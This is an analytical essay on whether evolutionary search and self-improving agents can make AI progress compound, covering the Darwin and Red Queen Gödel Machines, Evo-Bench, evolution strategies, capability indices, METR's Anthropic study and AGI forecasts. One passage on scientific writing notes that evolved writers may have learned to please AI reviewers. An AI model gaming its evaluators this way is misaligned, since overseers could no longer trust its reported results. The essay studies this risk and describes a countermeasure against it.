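### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training

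AlphaEvolve's proposer is a version of Gemini, so the system can improve its own base model by speeding up Gemini's training. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to tune kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a chip. The tuned kernels ran 23% faster on average, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

The 1% saving matters for compounding because the next model arrives sooner only if the whole training run gets shorter. A 23% speed-up cuts a kernel's running time by about 19%, so a total saving of 1% suggests that these kernels took up about 5% of the training time. Even cutting their running time to zero would therefore have saved only about 5%.

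Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a 1% saving equals about a day and a half of ordinary progress. The saving is still valuable to Google because training runs are expensive. But for the gains to compound, the slightly earlier Gemini would have to help AlphaEvolve find the next saving faster, and such a small head start can do little to help with that.

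### Agents that rewrite their own code

Training a new model takes months, so most experiments on self-improvement keep the model fixed and evolve the code around it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that edits its own program. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change on programming tasks.

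The first agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 iterations, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The new version entered the archive if it still ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

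The agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real programming issues, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several languages. Among other changes, the agent gained the ability to view selected lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and have another model pick the best. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost a significant amount in fees for model calls.

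The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but only 30.7% on the full benchmark. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to exaggerate the winner's ability. The 50.0% on SWE-bench also comes from tasks used in the search, so it may be somewhat too high.

Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent gained less on SWE-bench, where the score rose from 20.0% to 24.5%. The evolved code also worked with models that were not used in the search. On SWE-bench, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5% and that of OpenAI's o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%. These results are better evidence of a general benefit than a record on one mathematical problem, though all the tests were programming tasks.

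Zhang and colleagues also tested whether self-improvement mattered. In one comparison, the original agent wrote all the changes, however good its successors had become. Gains in that comparison tapered off early, which suggests that better agents wrote better changes. A compounding loop needs this feedback, but the result doesn't show that the feedback was strong enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

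Their test of the archive is weaker. The version without an archive always built on the most recent working agent, even if that agent was worse than its parent. It could not return to the best agent it had found, so sequential best-of-N might have done much better. The winning agent's ancestry includes two drops in score, which a strictly greedy search would have rejected, but a greedy search might have reached an equally good agent by another route.

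The design assumes that an agent that is better at programming tasks is also better at improving itself. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) say in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* that an agent's own success rate poorly predicts how well its descendants will do. Their system, like the earlier Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore favours parents whose whole family does well. It would tend to choose an agent that solves 40% of its tasks and whose family averages 45% over one that solves 50% but whose family averages 35%.

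### Evolving the evaluator too

The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves judges together with the agents they judge. It takes its name from a biological hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

The search runs in phases. In each phase, one fixed judge scores all the work, while new judges compete on a separate set of examples with known answers. At the end of the phase, the judge that does best on those examples takes over, and the system deletes every score that depended on the old one. Testing judges against known answers prevents agents and judges from simply drifting towards each other's preferences. But someone has to supply those answers, and Iacob and colleagues accept that relying on them alone may limit how good the judges can become.

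On a coding benchmark called DeepSWE, researchers added an evolving code reviewer to the ordinary tests. The resulting agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the agent from a similar search without the reviewer. The two searches did about equally well for the same number of tokens until the one without the reviewer stopped improving.

Both agents used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low setting for reasoning effort. A simple agent with the same model and setting scored 68.8%. At the high setting, the simple agent scored 83.0% and the evolved one 85.7%. The evolved code's advantage shrank from 13 points to less than three when the model reasoned for longer, which suggests that much of what the search found was a cheaper substitute for reasoning.

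The results on scientific writing are harder to interpret. A panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the evolved writers' papers, compared with 21.8% for the baseline. The papers may be better, or the writers may have learned what AI reviewers tend to accept. As a partial safeguard, the system rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted. This produced a reviewer that was equally strict with human and AI work.

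### Can today's models improve an agent's code?

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well nine models could improve the code of one shared agent. The agent started with little more than a tool for running commands. Each model revised the agent's code over several rounds, using the agent's results on 160 practice tasks. The final version was then tested on 448 tasks that the model had not been given before. The model inside the agent stayed the same throughout, so any gain had to come from the code.

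The best result came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which raised the overall score from 29.7 to 46.3. An agent built by people scored 47.5.

| Tasks | Starting agent | GPT-5.6 Sol's version | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
| Office work | 38.4 | 41.6 | 43.9 |
| General | 48.4 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| Overall | 29.7 | 46.3 | 47.5 |

Search tasks make up two-fifths of the overall score and account for about four-fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain. The starting agent was very poor at them, and the models improved it largely by working out how to navigate the web. The agent barely improved at office tasks, which needed more specialised procedures, and two of the nine models made it slightly worse at them.

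Huang and colleagues also found that progress stopped early. The models quickly found a good structure, then often damaged it with later changes. This fits the idea that improvement is fast at first but soon stops at a low level, at least for these models and budgets. But the experiment does not test whether improvements compound, because each model worked through a separate program that its changes could not affect, so a better agent was never given the job of improving agents.

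The final code did help other models when Huang and colleagues swapped them into the agent, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments. An evolved agent can therefore be useful with models other than the one it evolved with. Most of its ability still comes from the underlying model, and changing the code around a model can improve the agent only to a limited extent.

### Searching for better model designs

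Changing how models learn could have a larger effect, but testing each idea means training a model. In *Discovered, Not Designed*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the computation this requires. They ran five searches at once, each on a small part of the training data, with GPT-5.5 writing changes to a model's architecture or training code. When a change worked in one search, the system tested it in the other four. Changes that succeeded in at least two of those moved on to medium-sized tests, and the system trained models on the full dataset with the changes that passed.

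They compared this staged method with five direct searches, which trained on the full dataset every time and used the same total GPU computation. For a small language model with 185 million parameters, the staged method completed 100 iterations per search and the direct method 14. The staged method's best design improved average accuracy by 2.48% over the starting design, against 0.92% for the direct method. It also found 13 designs that met the standard for success, while the direct method found none. For a model that handles images as well as text, the staged method reduced prediction error by up to 8.78% and the direct method by up to 5.05%.

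These percentages are relative, so a 2.48% gain would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 51.2%. That is a real improvement for a change in design alone. The result supports allocating compute carefully more than it supports evolutionary search, because both methods used evolutionary search and differed mainly in where they spent compute.

Peng and colleagues also evolved reinforcement-learning algorithms for training models to write code. At a larger scale, the best design from their shared search beat the unmodified algorithm by 6.64%. This gain did not carry over to 632 new coding problems, of which the unmodified algorithm solved 23.26%, while the best designs from the shared and separate searches solved 23.10% and 22.94%. Designs for recommendation systems did better on new datasets, where all those tested from the shared search improved average performance.

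Success at 185 million parameters is also weak evidence about the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that the value of an algorithmic improvement can depend heavily on scale. A search that tests ideas on small models may miss ideas that help only large ones, and testing every idea at full size would allow very few iterations. In this respect, searching for better model designs is much harder than searching for better agent code.

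### Evolving the weights

An older form of evolution changes a model's weights directly. It needs no proposer, because the language model is now the thing that varies. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied it to models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they made N copies of the model, added different random noise to each copy's weights, and scored the copies on a task. They then updated the original weights, θ, by

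θ ← θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ,

where εₙ is the noise in copy n, Zₙ is how far its score was above or below average (in standard deviations), and α sets the size of the step.

For example, a model with a single weight might have two copies, one with noise +1 and the other with noise −1. If the first scores better, Z is +1 for the first and −1 for the second. Multiplying each Z by its noise gives +1 in both cases, so the weight moves up by α. With billions of weights, the same rule moves the model towards the noise in the better copies and away from the noise in the worse ones.

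Thirty copies per round were enough, which is surprising for a search over billions of weights. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) describes a possible explanation. Performance during fine-tuning seems to depend on relatively few directions in weight space, so a small number of copies can find a useful one.

Qiu and colleagues mainly tested their evolution strategy on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The strategy beat standard reinforcement learning on all seven models. The score of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters rose from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement-learning result was 32.5%.

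A later comparison, however, favored GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, over evolution. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on four tasks with two small models. GRPO did better in seven of the eight cases, usually by about four points or less.

Qiu and colleagues reported that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 37.3% on Countdown with evolution and 14.8% with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues later got 53.0% with evolution and 56.4% with GRPO. GRPO's score rose far more than evolution's, so much of evolution's original advantage may have come from a weak GRPO baseline.

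Abdi and colleagues also found that evolution damaged other skills. As the model learned Countdown, its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by about 10% from its peak, while training with GRPO left the score almost unchanged. If this happened in every round of a self-improvement loop, the model would get better at its current task but lose abilities it might need for the next.

In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute that the damage is inevitable. They found that models kept most of their other abilities under suitable settings, and they attribute Abdi and colleagues' result to overfitting on a small training set of 200 examples per task.

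Ba and colleagues compared GRPO with evolving a model's weights, using equal compute. GRPO improved the success rate of a single attempt more, while evolution improved the chance that at least one of 16 or 32 attempts would succeed. On the easier training task, GRPO lowered the chance of success within both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. GRPO seems to make a model repeat the solutions it already favours. Evolving the weights might therefore produce a model that is better at proposing solutions in a search loop, but these experiments did not test the trained models in one.

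In *Evolutionary System 2 Reasoning*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the bolder claim that evolution can give a weak model powerful reasoning ability. They used 15 puzzles from ARC-1, a benchmark in which a solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. For each puzzle, they evolved a separate population of 1,000 copies of a 7-billion-parameter model over 12 generations. The average score rose above that of GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting.

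Each model was scored on how closely its output matched the puzzle's correct answer. Evolution could use that answer to guide about 12,000 trials per puzzle, while GPT-5 had to solve each puzzle without it. Even with this help, only three of the 15 evolved models gave a perfect answer, and GPT-5 also solved three puzzles. Ma and colleagues did not test the evolved models on other puzzles and leave evolution across many tasks to future work. The experiment shows that evolution can fit a model's weights to a known answer, but not that it improves reasoning in general.

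### AI research as a whole

None of these experiments measures whether AI progress as a whole has begun to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In their data, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. They also assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each tripled every year. For progress to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain would therefore have to roughly double research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

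The actual productivity gain per point seems to be below the 15% threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger. Anthropic likewise found no sustained twofold acceleration in September 2026.

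The 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and engineering is only part of research. But the 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is included. Using that estimate in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on numbers that outsiders cannot measure well.

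More recent figures suggest that AI helps with AI research more than it did, though they don't measure how much sooner the next model arrives as a result. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance had grown a hundredfold in six months. In an April 2026 test of decisions in AI research, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

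These figures cover every kind of AI assistance, most of which is probably engineers using coding tools. Evolutionary search accounts for an unknown share. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, which is also where evolutionary search works best. They warn that automated optimisation of this kind may soon bring diminishing returns.

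They also describe a case in which algorithms improve faster and faster but broad ability does not. A system could keep getting better at code, mathematics and its own benchmarks without improving much at work that is hard to score. Broad ability could start to improve faster too if the search happened to find, for example, a training method that lets models learn new tasks from very few examples.

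## Trends in general capability, and forecasts drawn from them

The broadest measure of AI progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. It can still distinguish models after the best ones have reached the maximum score on any single test. Globaia, a dashboard that redraws Epoch's data, shows the best ECI score rising from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

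Epoch fits a capability score, C, for each model and a curve for each benchmark. If a benchmark has difficulty D and slope a, a model's expected score on it is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

If a benchmark has D = 150 and a = 0.2, a model with C = 140 should score about 12%, one with C = 150 should score 50%, and one with C = 160 should score 88%. On a benchmark with a steeper curve, models go from failing to near-perfect within a few points of C, and the benchmark can't be used to compare models above that range.

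Epoch arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models' scores are meaningful. No score represents human ability, so a score of 174 does not show how a model compares with people.

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the record has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. (Companies use reinforcement learning to train these models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.) The latest rise looks faster. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's Astra, released in September 2026, a score of 166. Going from 166 to 174 in about two months would be seven months of progress at the earlier rate. Some of that rise may not be real, because Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models. GPT-4's score, for example, is 126 in one edition and 122 in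 another.

The models' abilities are also more uneven than a single score can show. Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 despite a lower overall score. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the top two on the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch also tested whether models get better at a complex board game by playing it, and *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that they struggle to learn from experience.

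### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model may take much less time.

By April 2026, the longest horizon was about 17 hours, and it had doubled every 129 days since 2023. Horizons are much shorter when models must succeed more reliably. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first estimate for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%.

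METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly all of them, the estimate depends heavily on the few tasks it fails and on the shape of the curve beyond them. If the horizon kept doubling every 129 days after April, it would be about 60 hours by December 2026, but METR could not confirm that with its current tasks.

Even a much better set of tasks would not show general superhuman ability, because the time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. A 60-hour horizon would mean that a model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person 60 hours. It wouldn't show whether the model can do anything that people can't. There is also no agreed horizon at which software engineering becomes fully automated, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt that any finite horizon marks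 that point.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of mathematical problems that take experts hours or days, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Astra had scored 97.6% on this set, or 42 of the 43 problems. Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

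This is a remarkable change in 14 months, even allowing for the corrections. Few mathematicians, if any, could solve all 43 problems, because they come from different specialties, so the result may already be superhuman in breadth. But someone already knows the answer to each problem, so a perfect score does not show that a model can make discoveries. The problems also cover only one subject and have answers that are easy to check.

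### How much of the rise came from search around the model?

Both search systems and ordinary models have been tested on ARC-AGI, a family of abstract puzzle benchmarks. The original version, which Ma and colleagues used, consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which a few example pairs show the rule.

In late 2024, Jeremy Berman led a public ranking on these puzzles with an evolutionary loop around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He describes it in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*. The model wrote Python programs to transform the grids, and the loop ran each program on the example pairs. It ranked programs by how many examples they got exactly right, and broke ties by the number of correct cells. The best programs went back into the prompt for the model to revise. After generating up to 500 programs per puzzle, the system submitted the outputs of the best two.

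Berman also had to keep the search from getting stuck when it selected only the highest-scoring programs. Suppose 30 programs solve the first two examples and another solves only the third. Keeping the ten with the highest scores would discard the only program that solves the third example. Some of his prompts therefore combined several parent programs, with at least one parent for each example that had solved it.

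Berman's system scored 53.6%, compared with a previous record of 43% and 18% for the best models on their own. His own test suggests that evolution accounts for only part of the improvement over the models alone. On 60 training puzzles, he compared 200 independent programs with four generations of 50. The independent programs solved 42 puzzles and the evolved ones solved 45, a difference that could easily be luck.

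The evolutionary version solved 26 puzzles with its first generation of 50 programs, before any evolution, and 19 more with its other 150. Independent sampling would presumably also have solved about 26 with its first 50 programs, so its other 150 added about 16. Most of the benefit therefore came from writing many programs and testing them on the examples, with a small further gain from building on the best programs. Evolution may also have used more tokens, as it did in Oved and colleagues' tests.

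On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC-AGI, Johan Land's search system, built outside the model companies, led with 72.9% on 3 February 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed it with 84.6% by 12 February, at most nine days later. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July.

The companies' systems may also use search, so their results don't necessarily show that better models make search unnecessary. Google describes Deep Think as working on several ideas in parallel, but outsiders can't see how many attempts it makes or how it chooses between them. If it uses best-of-N sampling, its lead over Land is partly due to one search outperforming another.

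Reinforcement learning, like evolutionary search, works by variation and selection, but it stores the results in the model's weights during training instead of in an archive. A model trained this way may solve in one attempt a problem that an earlier model could solve only with an external search loop.

ARC-AGI-3 tests systems in interactive environments where they have to work out for themselves what to do. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness (the code around the model) and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. Changing the harness can therefore raise a score by about 37 points. But this gap doesn't measure what evolutionary search contributes, because managing context is a different technique.

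To separate the effects of the model and the search, researchers would have to run each generation of models with and without the search, at equal cost. They would also have to know how much searching the model was already doing internally, which companies rarely disclose. Public scores show that the combined systems improved very quickly, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the search.

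### Did scaling on passive data plateau?

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues predicted that progress from passive data alone would plateau, so continued progress by models that also use reinforcement learning can't settle whether they were right. Epoch tracks reasoning models separately, which allows a rough test. It finds that the record among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models. The individual records in its table complicate this comparison.

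| Period | Models setting the record | ECI at start and end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to April 2024 | Non-reasoning | 126.2 to 127.6 | 1.3 |
| April 2024 to February 2025 | Non-reasoning | 127.6 to 137.6 | 11.3 |
| September 2024 to June 2026 | Reasoning | 136.6 to 162.5 | 14.9 |

These rates use only the first and last record in each period, so they are less reliable than Epoch's fitted trends. Still, non-reasoning models improved much faster in the year after the prediction than in the year before it, with no sign of a plateau. The series ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which was already five points behind the reasoning model o1.

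That ending may mean that passive training ran into diminishing returns, or only that companies found reinforcement learning a better use of their money. We can't tell which from the scores. Non-reasoning models are also an imperfect stand-in for models trained only on passive data, since companies also trained them on human feedback and often on text from other models.

The effect of the later stages of training is easier to see in pairs of related models. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training the base version of its V3 model. R1 scores 139.7 and V3 scores 133.1, so reinforcement learning and longer reasoning together added about as much as a year of progress among non-reasoning models. The July 2025 reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scores 5.7 points higher than the non-reasoning version. But for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the difference is at most about a point.

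In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. However, the acceleration came about five months before the first reasoning model, so something else may have contributed, or the date may be slightly off. Later evidence for reinforcement learning's role in progress is stronger. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) attribute much of the progress of 2025 to reinforcement learning and say the gains came largely without larger training runs. They consider continued improvement more likely than a plateau.

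The strict prediction is still largely untested, because companies stopped relying on passive data before anyone saw the gains from it plateau. The evidence better supports Hughes and colleagues' broader claim that models would need to learn from experience. They listed four overlapping ways forward: reinforcement learning, self-improvement, task generation and evolutionary algorithms. Of these, reinforcement learning seems to have contributed most to the gains so far. That supports their view that passive data is not enough, but it is little evidence that evolution is the missing part.

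### A forecast from 2020

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (December 2020), Lukas Finnveden made an early attempt to predict what scaling would achieve. Finnveden compared models' scores on the benchmarks OpenAI had used to test GPT-3 with how well each model predicted text, then used scaling laws to estimate how larger models would do. GPT-3 fell on the trend set by smaller models. Near-perfect scores seemed more likely than not with 100,000 to a million times more training compute.

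On several of these benchmarks, high scores came much sooner. On the common-sense test HellaSwag, OpenAI reported 79.3% for GPT-3 and, in 2023, 95.3% for GPT-4. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates put it well below a thousand times GPT-3's. Better data and training methods may explain why so little extra compute was enough. Some test questions may also have leaked into the training data.

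Finnveden was right, however, that near-perfect scores on these benchmarks would probably not be enough to automate most of the economy. The same caution applies to the models that have saturated FrontierMath but fall short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

His extrapolation was also about larger models of the same kind, trained to predict text. Companies have since added reinforcement learning to the training, so later benchmark results are not a clean test of the 2020 curves.

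### METR's study of Anthropic

Current forecasts rely heavily on a METR report published on 5 November 2026, which found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives the main measurement. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen by about 29 points a year, up from about 15. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

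METR guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This updates the September finding that Anthropic had seen no sustained twofold acceleration. Most of the help comes from researchers using models as assistants, and METR does not credit evolutionary search in particular.

The estimate is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warns the index measures easily verified tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. When it added other companies' models, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. That could mean Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, though METR also sees reasons why 1.4 could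 be too low.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and some of the models behind the estimate are unreleased. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much", and notes that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. Publicly available models followed a nearly straight line until the summer of 2026, so Fable 5.2's jump may be the first public sign of the acceleration, or it may be a one-off.

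### Current forecasts

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades, partly because they concern different milestones. The table compares forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, the forecasting platform Metaculus, and the AI Futures Project. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's latest forecast.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
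|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | It arrives before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An AI researcher good enough that a company would give up its human researchers before its AIs | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
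| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

The 2050 figure assumes that the milestone arrives before 2100, and the panel's median forecast gave that an 80% chance. The implied chance of reaching it by 2050 is therefore roughly half of 80%, or 40%, and the overall chance passes 50% only after 2050. The calculation is approximate because it combines medians from different people. Superforecasters, who have good records on earlier questions, gave a median of 2047 under the same condition. The Forecasting Research Institute itself says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

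The Metaculus questions have less demanding criteria than the phrase "general AI" suggests, because a system could meet all of them without matching the best humans at anything. The weak version requires one system that can pass a conversation test, do well on school-level exams and learn an old video game. The stronger version adds a harder conversation test and the robotic assembly of a model car.

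Only the last of the five milestones is close to general superhuman ability. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) goes further and defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. An automated AI researcher could exist before superintelligence and might then help to build it.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have shifted a lot in a year. In December 2025, its new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one had. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, he gave a 50% chance of the automated AI researcher before 2029. After METR's report, all six forecasters, including Finnveden, said it would probably arrive in 2027.

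They used several methods. Extending the recent rise in "research taste" (how well a system chooses and designs experiments) gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI performs gives late 2027, and extending staff estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, is the median of only those runs of the project's model that match METR's estimate, which Lifland and colleagues convert to a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI.

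Most of these methods rely on data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Less than three months earlier, the probability of an acceleration that large by November was under 4% even in the most aggressive version of the model. The forecasters reasonably took the surprise as a reason to expect faster progress, but it is also a reason to trust the model less. They could not firmly establish why it had been wrong.

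Others read the same report differently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the change is in the right direction but puts the chance of an automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. According to Globaia, writers at the publication Scheme point out that a single jump fits METR's data as well as a feedback loop does. They expect superintelligence around 2030 if one larger training run caused the jump and the true acceleration is 1.2 to 1.5 times.

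### What the forecasts imply about evolutionary search

A system would meet these milestones whether it came from larger models, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search or an untried method, so the forecasts can't show how likely the evolutionary route is. But they set an upper limit, since the chance that evolutionary search reaches a milestone by some date can't exceed the chance that any method does. For example, if there is a 40% chance of reaching the panel's milestone by 2050, and evolutionary search is essential in a quarter of the cases where that happens, the chance for that route is 10%. The one-quarter share is only an illustration, and none of these forecasters has estimated the real figure.

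A shorter forecast raises the limit but doesn't make evolutionary search more likely to be the reason. If AI assistants and reinforcement learning produce an automated researcher in 2027, they may do so without an evolutionary loop. It would be more useful for forecasters to ask whether a system with the same model and budget would fail to reach the milestone without evolutionary search.
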